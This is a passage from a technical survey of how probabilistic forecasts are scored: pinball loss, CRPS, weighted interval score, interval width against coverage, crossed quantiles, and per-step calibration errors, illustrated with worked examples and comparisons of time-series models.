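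The uniqueness result requires both translation invariance and symmetry. Doubling the loss at the lower end keeps translation invariance but breaks symmetry, and cubing the outcome and endpoints does the reverse. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) overstates the result by citing it for translation invariance alone. A utility company that is harmed much more by shortages than by surpluses may have good reason to give up symmetry.

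The interval score also applies only to central intervals. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the central 80% interval runs from 0.11 to 2.30 and the shortest one from 0 to 1.61. Both cover 80%, and the shortest interval is 27% narrower, but its expected interval score is worse, at 3.61 against 3.25. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that no consistent score exists for shortest intervals over the kinds of distributions that matter in practice, so changing the score would not solve this. An evaluator should therefore tell forecasters which type of interval to submit.

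### Many levels and the CRPS

To evaluate a whole predictive distribution, one can average the pinball loss over all quantile levels. Twice this average is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = 2 ∫ L(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1.

The CRPS is usually defined differently, as the integral of the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability curve and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* that the two formulas agree. The factor of 2 is convenient because it makes the CRPS equal the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value.

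Benchmarks replace the integral with a finite set of levels, most often the nine deciles. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and the forecast is correct, the expected pinball loss at each level is the height of the bell curve at that quantile, which is 0.399 at the median and 0.176 at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels. Twice the mean over the nine deciles is 0.617. This is 9% higher than the CRPS, which is 1/√π, or 0.564, because the deciles leave out the outermost levels, where the expected losses are smallest. Dividing the sum by ten instead of nine gives 0.556, which is only 1.5% too low. This is the same as joining the losses with straight lines and assuming that they fall to zero at levels 0 and 1.

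For evenly spaced levels, *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) estimates the CRPS as twice the average pinball loss. Unevenly spaced levels need unequal weights, because equal weights would overemphasise the regions where levels are close together. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) weights levels such as 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 according to the gaps between them. *TabICLv2* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, instead draws straight lines between the predicted quantiles and integrates the loss along them exactly.

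A better approximation still omits what happens outside the outermost levels. Meyer and colleagues found that the t0-alpha package returned the model's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles for every level further out, so its nominal 98% interval was an 80% interval. This error does not change a score over the nine deciles, and it barely changes even the exact CRPS. In the normal example, cutting off the tails of a correct forecast in this way raises the CRPS by 0.9%, from 0.564 to 0.569, but more than doubles the expected interval score of the 98% interval, from 5.3 to 12.0.

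Bracher and colleagues saw a similar effect among 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge. Two models with accurate centres but tails that were too thin did fairly well on the CRPS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a model gave to the actual outcome. Anyone who needs reliable 98% intervals should therefore check the interval score for that level as well as the CRPS.

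### The weighted interval score

Forecasters in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams in the United States, submitted a median and eleven central intervals. Bracher and colleagues describe how to combine them into a weighted interval score. For a median m and K intervals, it is

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½).

The weights αₖ/2 cancel the factors 2/αₖ in the interval scores, so the result is twice the mean pinball loss over all 2K + 1 quantiles. It therefore also approximates the CRPS, and it splits into three parts. Dispersion comes from the interval widths, overprediction from outcomes below an interval or the median, and underprediction from outcomes above them.

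Suppose the forecast with the interval from 10 to 20 has a median of 14, and the outcome is 23. The median contributes ½ × 9 = 4.5 and the interval contributes 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the WIS is 8.5/1.5 = 5.67. The interval's width accounts for 0.1 × 10/1.5 = 0.67. The remaining (3 + 4.5)/1.5 = 5.00 is underprediction, where 3 is the outcome's distance above the interval and 4.5 is the median's contribution. The pinball losses at the three levels are 1.3, 4.5 and 2.7, and twice their mean is also 5.67.

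The split helps explain why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two FluSight models, KCDE and SARIMA, over the 2016/17 season. KCDE had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, so nearly all of the difference came from penalties for outcomes outside them. Coverage alone would have favoured SARIMA, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, which is closer to the nominal level than KCDE's 100%. KCDE's intervals covered more outcomes than they needed to but were better placed, though one season is a short test.

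Like the CRPS, the WIS rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome. In another example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of a count has a mean of 60 and a second, narrower forecast has a mean of 80. If the outcome is 190, the second has the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 compared with 103.9. The first has the better logarithmic score, because its heavier tail makes 190 slightly less implausible. The second would have been more useful to a hospital planning beds, because its 0.95 quantile was 128 beds, compared with only 118 for the first.

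### Factors, sums and sets of levels

Published scores with the same name often differ by a constant, and sometimes by more. The table gives the expected score under six conventions for the same perfect forecast, a standard normal distribution for standard normal outcomes. None of the scores is divided by the scale of the data.

| Levels | Factor 2 | Combined by | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
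| all (exact CRPS) | yes | integral | 0.564 |
| nine deciles | yes | mean | 0.617 |
| nine deciles | no | mean | 0.309 |
| nine deciles | yes | sum | 5.556 |
| 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub | yes | mean | 0.503 |
| nine levels of the M5 competition | no | mean | 0.186 |

Even papers that use the same name for the loss differ on whether to include the factor of 2. *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (2023) includes it in its weighted quantile loss and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) omits it, so identical forecasts would score half as much in *WhatIf-Bench*. The M5 retail forecasting competition also omitted it, as the formula in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) shows. GIFT-Eval includes the factor and reports the result as CRPS. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) explains that this score is actually a mean weighted quantile loss over a finite set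 of levels, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes.

It is harder to tell whether a score is a sum or a mean, because formulas and code sometimes disagree. Shchur and colleagues' printed formula for the scaled quantile loss in fev-bench sums over the nine deciles, but the source code in AutoGluon's *Metrics*, the documentation of their evaluation package, averages over them. The printed formula would therefore give scores nine times as high as those on the leaderboard. AutoGluon's main library has the same mismatch between its printed formulas and its code. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives a mean without the factor of 2, although its experiments use the fev-bench package. Fakoor and colleagues define the WIS as a sum, so for the Hub's 23 levels it is 23 times as large as under Bracher and colleagues' definition.

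Dividing a model's score by a baseline's cancels constants like these if the same code produced both scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of the choice of quantile levels. The Hub's levels include six outside the range of the deciles (0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99), so they give some weight to errors in the tails that the deciles miss. Two models can therefore swap ranks when the levels change.

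The constant that relates quantile scores to the interval score is safer to derive than to copy. Corani and colleagues include a factor of 2 in their quantile score, but their printed identity for the interval score multiplies the sum of two such scores by 2/α, which is correct only without that factor. For the interval from 10 to 20 and an outcome of 23, their definition gives quantile scores of 2.6 and 5.4. The printed identity then gives 80, twice the true interval score of 40. With the factor of 2 in the quantile score, the correct constant is 1/α, as in the appendix by Bracher and colleagues.

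The same paper gives the CRPS as twice the integral of its quantile scores, which would be 1.13 for the perfect normal forecast. The slip seems to be confined to the formulas, because the reported simulation results, 0.56 for the CRPS and 0.35 for the quantile score at the 0.9 level, match the original definition. Evaluators can test their own code by scoring correct normal forecasts on simulated data and comparing the average score with the table.

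### Crossed quantiles

A model that predicts each quantile separately may put its 0.9 quantile below its 0.8 quantile, which is impossible for a probability distribution. If the two ends of an interval cross, its width is negative and it can't contain any outcome, so it lowers both average width and coverage.

The usual repair is to sort the forecasts, giving the smallest value to the lowest level and so on. This never makes the total pinball loss worse. To see why, write the loss as

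L = q(y − ŷ) + max(ŷ − y, 0).

The second term does not depend on the level, so its sum stays the same when values move between levels. The first term contains −qŷ, and the sum of these products is lowest when the largest values belong to the highest levels. If the utility's 0.8 quantile is 1,000 megawatts and its 0.9 quantile is 990, swapping them reduces the total loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1, whatever the demand. Fakoor and colleagues prove the result for any number of levels and show that it also holds for isotonic regression, which would replace both values with their average, 995.

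The guarantee can fail if the levels have different weights. Suppose an evaluator counts the 0.9 level three times as much as the 0.8 level, and demand is exactly 990. The weighted loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 before sorting and 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 3 after. Kim and colleagues found exactly when this can happen with two levels. If the higher level has the larger weight, sorting is safe as long as that weight times (1 − q) is no greater than the same product for the lower level. In this example the products are 0.3 and 0.2, so the condition fails. If the lower level has the larger weight, sorting is safe as long as that weight times q is no greater than the same product for the higher level. The WIS is safe because it weights all its quantiles equally. A plain average of interval scores is also safe, since its weights of 2/α just satisfy the conditions.

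Sorting can still change coverage. In the example, it raises the 0.9 quantile from 990 to 1,000 and lowers the 0.8 quantile from 1,000 to 990. If demand is 995, it is now covered at the 0.9 level but no longer at the 0.8 level. The average coverage over the two levels stays the same, but coverage at each level may move away from its target.

Quantiles can cross often when a method corrects each one's coverage separately as new outcomes arrive. Ding and colleagues found that one such method, applied to forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, produced crossed quantiles at 87% of time steps on average. They also proved that neither sorting the corrected quantiles nor applying isotonic regression to them preserves their long-run coverage in general. Their alternative orders the forecasts at each step and bases the next correction on the coverage of the ordered forecasts. Similarly, an evaluation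 of an existing model should sort the quantiles first, compute coverage, width and pinball loss from the same sorted values, and report how often the original quantiles crossed.

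## Interval width and its trade-off with coverage

The average width of n intervals, each running from lᵢ to uᵢ, is

W = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

This formula doesn't include the outcomes, so a forecaster can make W as small as they like by issuing narrow intervals that miss them. Width therefore means little without the corresponding coverage.

### Average and median width

Suppose two forecasters predict the utility's daily peak demand. One issues intervals 150 megawatts wide on nine days out of ten and 700 megawatts wide on the remaining days, when a storm is likely. The other issues intervals 190 megawatts wide every day. The first forecaster's intervals have a larger mean width (205 megawatts against 190) but a smaller median width (150 against 190).

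The average width is more useful if each extra megawatt of width costs the same, for example because the utility keeps reserve capacity for the whole range. The median width describes a typical day and is barely affected by a few extremely wide intervals. If a numerical error makes one of 1,680 intervals a million megawatts wide, the average rises by almost 600 megawatts, while the median barely changes.

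The same property makes the median easy to game. On 49% of days, a forecaster could issue intervals so wide that they always contain the outcome, and on the other days issue intervals that cover only 61% of outcomes, for an overall coverage of 80%. If the errors are normally distributed, the median width would be a third below that of a forecaster who aims for 80% coverage every day, while the average width could be very large. The mean interval score includes the average width, so "width" below means the average unless stated otherwise.

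### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gave the usual rule for weighing the two properties, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For intervals, the rule means choosing the narrowest among those with correct coverage. Askanazi and colleagues prefer these because a forecaster who achieves the right coverage with shorter intervals presumably has better information.

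The rule gives no ranking when coverages differ. Suppose one forecaster covers 76% of outcomes with intervals averaging 180 megawatts wide, and another covers 78% with intervals averaging 200 megawatts. Neither meets the condition, and the rule doesn't specify how much extra width is acceptable for each additional percentage point of coverage.

Choosing the narrowest intervals among forecasters whose measured coverage is close to 80% still tends to favor those whose true coverage is too low by an amount too small to detect. With 20 windows and strongly correlated misses, the standard error of coverage was about 5 percentage points, so a forecaster with 75% true coverage would often be accepted. For normally distributed errors, a 75% interval is 10% narrower than an 80% one.

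Askanazi and colleagues derive the rule from a game in which the forecaster is penalised for width and an opponent sets the penalty for covering too little, with no upper limit. Any shortfall could then bring an infinite penalty, so the forecaster first secures the coverage and then minimises the width. They consider the rule too harsh for evaluation, because an interval with 79.9% coverage does as badly as one with 10%.

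A more limited penalty adds a fixed percentage to the width for each percentage point of missing coverage. The right percentage is hard to choose because it depends on the target coverage and the distribution of the outcome. For a normal outcome, reducing coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the interval by about 4%, so a smaller penalty would reward the forecaster for covering too little. Reducing it from 80% to 79% shortens the interval by only 2.2%.

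### What the interval score charges for width

The interval score does specify how to weigh width against misses. Moving the upper end of an interval out by a small distance adds that distance to the width. If the outcome lies above the interval, the move also cuts the penalty by 2/α times the distance (ten times for an 80% interval). As in the shop's ordering problem, the move therefore improves the expected score, by lowering it, exactly when the chance of exceeding the upper end is above α/2, here 10%. The same rule applies to the lower end.

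If exactly 10% of outcomes fall beyond one end of a central 80% interval, moving that end out to the next possible value adds as much width as it removes in expected penalty, so the expected score stays the same. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The interval from 1 to 2 covers 80% of outcomes, and the interval from 0 to 3 covers all of them but is three times as wide. Both are valid central 80% intervals, because the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are not unique, and both have an expected score of 3. Two equally good forecasters can therefore report quite different widths on count data.

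For a continuous outcome, the best interval is unique. The table shows the expected score of 80% intervals centred on 0 when the outcome is standard normal. The half-width is the distance from the centre to either end.

| Half-width | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 68% | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 1.28 | 80% | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 |
| 1.64 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.42 | 3.71 |
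| 2.56 | 99% | 5.13 | 0.03 | 5.16 |

The correct interval has the lowest score, but moderate errors in width raise the score only slightly. Coverage that is 12 points too low raises it by about 4.5%, and coverage that is 10 points too high raises it by 5.6%. Near the best width, narrowing the interval adds almost as much in penalties as it removes in width, so the score hardly changes. The score rises quickly only further from the best width, and doubling the correct width raises it by 47%.

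Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) found intervals of this last kind in *Foundation or Formula*, where they compared TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecaster that Google released in August 2026, with five classical methods on simulated series. In one of their nine designs, the level of the series jumps 70% of the way through the history, by ten times the noise's standard deviation. The methods then forecast the next 12 steps.

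The jump inflated the classical methods' variance estimates. Their 80% intervals covered 97% to 100% of outcomes and were 4.8 to 10.4 times as wide as the typical one-step change in the history. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide, at 3.0 to 5.1 times that change. Its interval score averaged 4.55, compared with 7.13 to 9.35 for the classical methods.

Point accuracy explains almost none of this difference. Averaged over the four history lengths, the scaled point error was 0.841 for automatic exponential smoothing and 0.835 for TimesFM-3, but the interval score of exponential smoothing was 58% higher. Someone who looked only at coverage and treated 80% as a minimum would have chosen a classical method, with intervals twice as wide as necessary.

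### Intervals whose ends are not specified

Askanazi and colleagues consider an evaluator who has long records of 80% intervals from two forecasters but doesn't know which quantiles the intervals run between. One forecaster may have left out 10% of the probability on each side, and the other may have left out all 20% at the top.

They describe what a loss should do in this situation. It should trade width against coverage, and never score arbitrarily short intervals better than the best interval. Its expected value should be lowest for the shortest interval with correct coverage. The evaluator should also be able to compute it without knowing the true distribution of the outcomes. None of the approaches they examined meets all of these requirements in general.

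The interval score can rank the shortest interval below the central one, as with the exponential waiting times, and even below a miscalibrated one. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a nominal level of 75% and a skewed distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with most of its probability near 0. The shortest interval with 75% coverage has a length of 0.13 and an expected score of 0.29. A second forecaster aims for the central interval but places both ends too high. The resulting interval has a length of 0.19 and covers only 70%, but its expected score is better, at 0.26, because its ends are closer to the quantiles that minimize the expected score.

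Losses built only from width and hits can favor intervals with lower coverage when the outcome becomes more variable. The simplest such loss adds c for each unit of width and subtracts 1 for each hit. With c = 0.1755, the best interval for a standard normal outcome is the 80% interval. If the standard deviation of the outcome rises to 2, the best interval under the same loss covers only 39%. At 2.5, it is a single point with zero coverage. Askanazi and colleagues call this collapse Casella's paradox. Changing the units of measurement can also cause it, since c applies to each unit of width. To prevent it, the evaluator would have to set c from the true distribution, which nobody knows and which may change from day to day.

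No better loss would help in general, because Brehmer and Gneiting's proof rules out a consistent score for the shortest interval. One of their examples, due to earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, shows why. With a nominal level of 80%, take two distributions:

- Distribution A spreads 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% between 2 and 5. Its shortest 80% interval runs from 0 to 1.
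- Distribution B spreads 80% evenly between 0 and 2, and the other 20% between 2 and 5. Its shortest 80% interval runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose a weighted coin toss determines which distribution the outcome comes from. Even if the chance of B is very small, the interval from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 80% of the probability, so the shortest interval that contains at least 80% runs from 0 to 2.

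A suitable score would have to give the short interval the better expected score under A and the long interval the better one under B. The difference between their expected scores changes linearly as the probability of B rises from 0 to 1, so at some probability in between the two intervals must tie. Only the long interval is correct there, but whatever the score, a forecaster has no reason to report it over the short one.

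Their results cover both counts and continuous outcomes. They don't cover distributions with some probability density everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions, so a suitable score might still exist for a restricted class. The difficulty does not arise for a single-peaked symmetric distribution, because its shortest interval is also its central one.

One valid way to compare width and coverage is to fix the width and ask each forecaster for the range of that width most likely to contain the outcome. For example, if the utility has 200 megawatts of flexible capacity, it could ask for the 200-megawatt range most likely to contain demand. Counting how often the outcome falls inside the range is then a consistent score, and Brehmer and Gneiting proved that it is essentially the only one. But the answers show only where each forecaster expects demand to be, not how uncertain they are.

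Askanazi and colleagues concluded that forecasters might do better to publish full probability distributions instead of intervals. Diebold, a co-author, repeated that view in a 2020 blog post welcoming Brehmer and Gneiting's result.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Some researchers instead combine coverage and width directly in one number. A well-known example is the coverage width-based criterion of Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), from *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method*. It is

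CWC = R × [1 + γ exp(η(μ − C))],

where R is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, C is the measured coverage and μ is the target. The evaluator chooses η, which sets the severity of the penalty. The switch γ is 0 if C reaches the target and 1 if it doesn't. Lower values are better.

The switch makes the criterion jump when coverage falls below the target. If the utility's 80% intervals contain 1,344 of its 1,680 readings, coverage is exactly 80% and the criterion equals R. With η = 50, one fewer reading inside the intervals raises the criterion to 2.03 times R. A perfect forecaster falls short of the target by chance in about half of all tests, and its criterion then at least doubles.

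The CWC penalty for a real shortfall in coverage depends almost entirely on η. In the normal example, the interval with 68% coverage has an interval score 4.5% above the best. With η = 10, its CWC is about 3 times that of the correct interval, and with η = 50 it is 276 times. No property of the forecasts determines which of these penalties is right.

Because the penalty multiplies the width, an interval of zero width has a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even though it covers nothing. This is an extreme case of Casella's paradox. Adding the penalty to the width would fix this, but the criterion, like coverage, would still not measure how far observations fall outside the interval.

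Brehmer and Gneiting's proof concerns scores that are computed for each forecast and then averaged, so it doesn't apply directly to the CWC, which applies its penalty to the coverage of the whole test. But pooling coverage creates its own incentive to depart from honest intervals. Suppose that half of all days are calm, with a standard deviation of 1, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 3. An honest forecaster covers 80% of outcomes on both kinds of day, with an average width of 5.13. Another covers 92% on calm days and 68% on volatile ones. Overall coverage is still 80%, but the average width is only 4.73, because the intervals narrow more on volatile days than they widen on calm ones.

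The second forecaster's CWC is better by 8%, but its intervals fail most often when the utility most needs them. An evaluator who maximised sharpness subject to calibration, but checked only overall coverage, would also choose this forecaster. The honest forecaster has the better expected interval score, at 7.02 against 7.46.

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the interval score for undercoverage beyond a tolerance. With this penalty, a 12-point shortfall in coverage worsens the score by more than 4.5%, which many users would want. In a long test, the penalty shouldn't change what an honest forecaster reports, since their coverage will be close to the target. In a short test, a chance shortfall can trigger the penalty but a chance excess brings no reward, so forecasters can improve their expected score by reporting slightly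 wider intervals. The tolerance reduces this effect.

### Accuracy against calibration

A badly calibrated forecaster can do better on the interval score and the pinball loss than a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose the outcome is x plus noise, where x and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the utility's case, x might be the effect of tomorrow's temperature.

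One forecaster knows x and centres the interval on it, but uses a half-width of 1.00. This interval covers 68% of outcomes and has an expected score of 3.67. A second forecaster ignores x, so to them the outcome has a variance of 2. They use the correct half-width for that variance, 1.81, and cover exactly 80% of outcomes, but their expected score is 4.96. If the first forecaster halved their half-width to 0.50, their coverage would fall to 38% and their expected score would be about as bad as the second forecaster's.

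Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) that the pinball loss can be inadequate for both evaluating and training models. Adler and colleagues cite the paper for the objection that pinball-type scores mix calibration with sharpness and can give too much weight to sharpness.

Adler and colleagues' main example is a dataset of glucose readings taken every five minutes from 16 people. The classical ARIMA method had the lowest weighted quantile loss of the seven models, 56.26, just ahead of the pretrained model TiRex with 56.56. But ARIMA was also one of the worst-calibrated models, so a low quantile loss does not imply good calibration. Its calibration error (PCE) was 0.141, compared with 0.031 for TiRex, and its intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's. Its central intervals covered 78% of outcomes on average, when they should have covered 50%.

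ARIMA's intervals were far too wide, however, so the example doesn't show a bias towards sharpness. N-BEATS likewise had the lowest quantile loss on a dataset of daily crime reports, despite a PCE of 0.103 and intervals about twice as wide as those of the pretrained models. ARIMA's lead on the glucose data may well be chance, since it is only 0.5% and comes from 16 people.

Point accuracy doesn't fully explain ARIMA's lead either, since TiRex had the lower scaled point error (5.84 against 5.96). The point error divides each forecast's errors by how much the series moved during the same window, so calm periods count for more in it than in the quantile loss. ARIMA may have done relatively well in volatile periods.

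Adler and colleagues also found that the quantile loss and the interval score often correlate strongly with point error across the series of a dataset. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because every model has large point errors and large quantile losses on a hard-to-predict series. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the scores rank the wrong model first on a given series.

Defenders of the scores reply that they measure the overall value of a forecast, of which calibration is one part. The utility would be better off with the forecaster who knows the temperature, even at 68% coverage. An evaluator who wants to see the parts separately can split the score:

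expected score = uncertainty − information + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the expected score of a calibrated forecast that uses no information about the particular day, 4.96 in the example. Information is how much a forecaster's knowledge could lower that score if the forecast were calibrated. Knowing x could lower it to 3.51, so the information is 1.45. Miscalibration is the increase in the score from using the wrong width, 3.67 − 3.51 = 0.16. The first forecaster's score is therefore 4.96 − 1.45 + 0.16 = 3.67. For the second forecaster, information and miscalibration are both zero. Hersbach (2000), in *Decomposition of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Ensemble Prediction Systems*, split the CRPS in a similar way.

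With real data, the evaluator can estimate how much miscalibration worsens the score by adjusting the quantiles until their coverage is right, scoring them again, and measuring the improvement. The evaluator should fit the adjustment on separate data, because fitting it to the test outcomes would overstate the improvement.

The split also helps explain the glucose result. If two models have almost the same score and one is much worse calibrated, the worse-calibrated model must contain more information, and it might score better after recalibration. This matters when choosing a model, because an interval with the wrong width is usually easier to fix than a forecast that ignores the temperature. But the possibility of recalibration doesn't help someone who has to use the intervals unchanged and relies on the 80%. The reply supports using the score to rank forecasts, but Adler and colleagues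 are still right that the score doesn't establish calibration.

In practice, coverage and pinball loss conflict most when methods have similar pinball losses. Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 and a combination of three classical methods on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The 80% intervals from TimesFM-3 covered 76.5% of outcomes, and those from the combination covered 80.1%. TimesFM-3 had a slightly lower pinball loss (0.363 versus 0.365), but a user who needs reliable 80% intervals could reasonably choose the combination.

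A clearer example is an April 2026 comparison of training methods, *Sliding-Window Reordering with Overlap Averaging*. In it, Bakhshaliyev, Landwehr and colleagues propose Temporal Patch Shuffle (TPS), which creates additional training data by cutting each series into overlapping pieces, shuffling some of them and averaging the overlaps. They used TPS to train DLinear, a simple linear model, to predict nine quantiles on four datasets of electricity transformer readings. The table shows results for three of the datasets, averaged over four horizons and five training runs. The TPS figures for ETTm2 come from Wizwand's *Probabilistic forecasting on ETTm2*, an online listing of benchmark results.

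| Dataset | Training data | Pinball loss | Coverage of 80% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | original | 0.1752 | 82.8% | 1.389 |
| ETTh1 | with TPS | 0.1727 | 79.2% | 1.232 |
| ETTh2 | original | 0.1764 | 79.1% | 1.356 |
| ETTh2 | with TPS | 0.1636 | 73.9% | 1.024 |
| ETTm2 | original | 0.1341 | 81.6% | 1.074 |
| ETTm2 | with TPS | 0.1333 | 75.2% | 0.835 |

On ETTh1, TPS lowers the pinball loss, narrows the intervals and moves coverage closer to 80%. On ETTh2, coverage drops 5 percentage points, but the loss falls by a substantial 7%. On ETTm2, the loss falls by only 0.6%, while the intervals narrow by 22% and coverage goes from slightly above 80% to almost 5 points below it.

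TPS has the lowest pinball loss on ETTm2. FreqMask, a method in the same comparison that removes some of the frequencies in a series, has a loss of 0.1340, which is 0.5% higher. Its coverage is 80.4%, so its intervals contain the true value about as often as they should. The ranking is also uncertain because the test period covers about 120 days. Repeating the training five times averages out the randomness of the training but not the peculiarities of those days.

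Bakhshaliyev and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between calibration and sharpness, and suggest that recalibrating afterwards may help in some settings. Their separate test of point forecasts on ETTm2 supports this suggestion, since TPS lowered DLinear's mean squared error from 0.276 to 0.261, or 5%. TPS may therefore have added information whose benefit was largely offset by the overly narrow intervals. If so, widening the intervals until they cover 80% should lower the pinball loss further.

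## Coverage across long horizons

Coverage is usually calculated over all the steps of a forecast together, whether there are 96 or 720. Suppose the utility's 80% intervals for the coming week cover 95% of outcomes in the first half of the week and 65% in the second half. Overall coverage is 80%, but the early intervals are too wide and the later ones too narrow. An engineer who plans maintenance five days ahead relies on the later intervals, which miss 35% of outcomes instead of the stated 20%.

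Averaging over steps can also hide which forecaster is better at a particular step. In Wang and Girolimetto's electricity price comparison, all five methods had coverage close to the nominal 90% at each of the four steps. A feedback method called conformal PID had the best interval score at 15 minutes ahead, 44.8 compared with 56.4 to 58.1 for the others, but the worst at one hour ahead, 147.3 compared with 118.2 to 132.4. Over all four steps, it came third.

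### A hierarchy of calibration errors

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* builds on probabilistic calibration error (PCE), the average absolute gap between quantile levels and their coverage, and computes such errors in four ways:

- The pooled error uses the coverage of each quantile over all steps together.
- The per-step error uses the coverage at each step separately, and then averages the errors over the steps.
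- The conditional error also separates the forecasts for each step by the value they predict, so that high and low forecasts have to be calibrated separately.
- The worst-step conditional error is the conditional error at the step where it is largest.

Each error on this list is at least as large as the one before it. At a single quantile level, coverage may be too high at some steps, which gives positive gaps, and too low at others, which gives negative gaps. The pooled error averages these gaps before taking the absolute value, so they can cancel. The per-step error takes absolute values before averaging, which prevents cancellation, so it can't be smaller than the pooled error. The two errors are equal only if no level has gaps in both directions.

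Suppose a forecast has two steps, and the 0.9 quantile covers 96% of outcomes at step 1 and 84% at step 2. The gaps are +6 and −6 points. Pooled coverage is 90%, so the pooled error is 0, but the per-step error is 6 points. If the coverages were 96% and 92%, the gaps would both be positive, at +6 and +2 points, and the pooled and per-step errors would both be 4 points.

The same argument applies to groups of forecasts within a step. Suppose that at each step, half of the forecasts have a low 0.9 quantile and half have a high one. At step 1, the low ones cover 92% and the high ones 100%, so the gaps are +2 and +10 points and still average 6. At step 2, the low ones cover 74% and the high ones 94%, so the gaps are −16 and +4 points, and their absolute values average 10 instead of 6. The conditional error is 8 points over both steps and 10 points at the worst step.

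Real forecasts don't divide cleanly into two groups, so instead of choosing groups by hand, the study fits a curve of coverage against the predicted value for each step and quantile level. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, so it misses cases where coverage falls as the predicted value rises. It also picks up chance patterns. On datasets with fewer than 50 windows, conditioning on the predicted value raised the error by 0.063 on average, and chance alone would have raised it by 0.043.

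### Fourteen models on GIFT-Eval

The study tested 14 pretrained models on the short-horizon tasks of 55 GIFT-Eval configurations, where a configuration is a dataset at one sampling frequency. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Pooled error | Per-step error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
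| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Across all 14 models, the pooled error averages 0.069 and the per-step error averages 0.097, which is 40% higher. Some of this difference is sampling error, because each step has only one outcome per window and its measured coverage is therefore less precise than the pooled figure. With 50 independent windows, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected per-step error of about 0.05.

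To check for this, the study compared the differences with resampled data in which every step had the same coverage. For 82% of the 686 model and dataset pairs it could test, the difference between the per-step and pooled errors was statistically significant at the 5% level. Coverage therefore varies between steps for most pairs, but by less than the 40% suggests.

Across all forecast steps combined, Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The study used 100 sampled paths per forecast, but raising the number to 500 changed Sundial's errors by less than 0.002, so the number of paths doesn't explain why its intervals are too narrow.

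The clearest case of cancellation comes from Moirai-Small on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. Its pooled error was only 0.008, but its per-step error was 0.098, and at some of the 48 steps coverage was off by as much as 38 percentage points. The gaps varied with the time of day rather than the distance from the forecast origin. The 48-hour windows were placed end to end, so they all started at the same hour and each step always fell at the same time of day. If the windows had started at every hour of the day, each step would have mixed all times of day, and most of the gaps would have cancelled out in the per-step error too. Evaluators should therefore also check coverage by hour of the day, or by any other feature that users care about.

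Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly air pollution had low pooled error (0.015) and per-step error (0.032), but their calibration varied with the predicted value. When the model's 0.1 quantile was among the lowest fifth of predictions, only 2% of outcomes fell below it. When it was among the highest fifth, 26% did. The forecasts were too extreme, so pollution tended to be lower than expected when the model predicted a peak. The study found the same pattern for several other models and datasets.

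For 21 of the configurations, GIFT-Eval also has medium and long tasks. The study averaged the errors of the 14 models on these.

| Task | Average number of steps | Pooled error | Per-step error | Error at the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| Medium | 491 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Long | 737 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.297 |

From short to long tasks, the per-step error doubles and the error at the worst step more than doubles. Part of this increase would happen even if calibration stayed the same. Long tasks have fewer windows, so chance adds more to the error at each step, and the largest error among 737 steps will usually exceed the largest among 49. The pooled error is less sensitive to both effects, and it still rises by 73%, so calibration probably gets worse at long horizons, though by less than the last column suggests. A single correction for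 all steps can't fully fix this, because it moves coverage in the same direction at every step.
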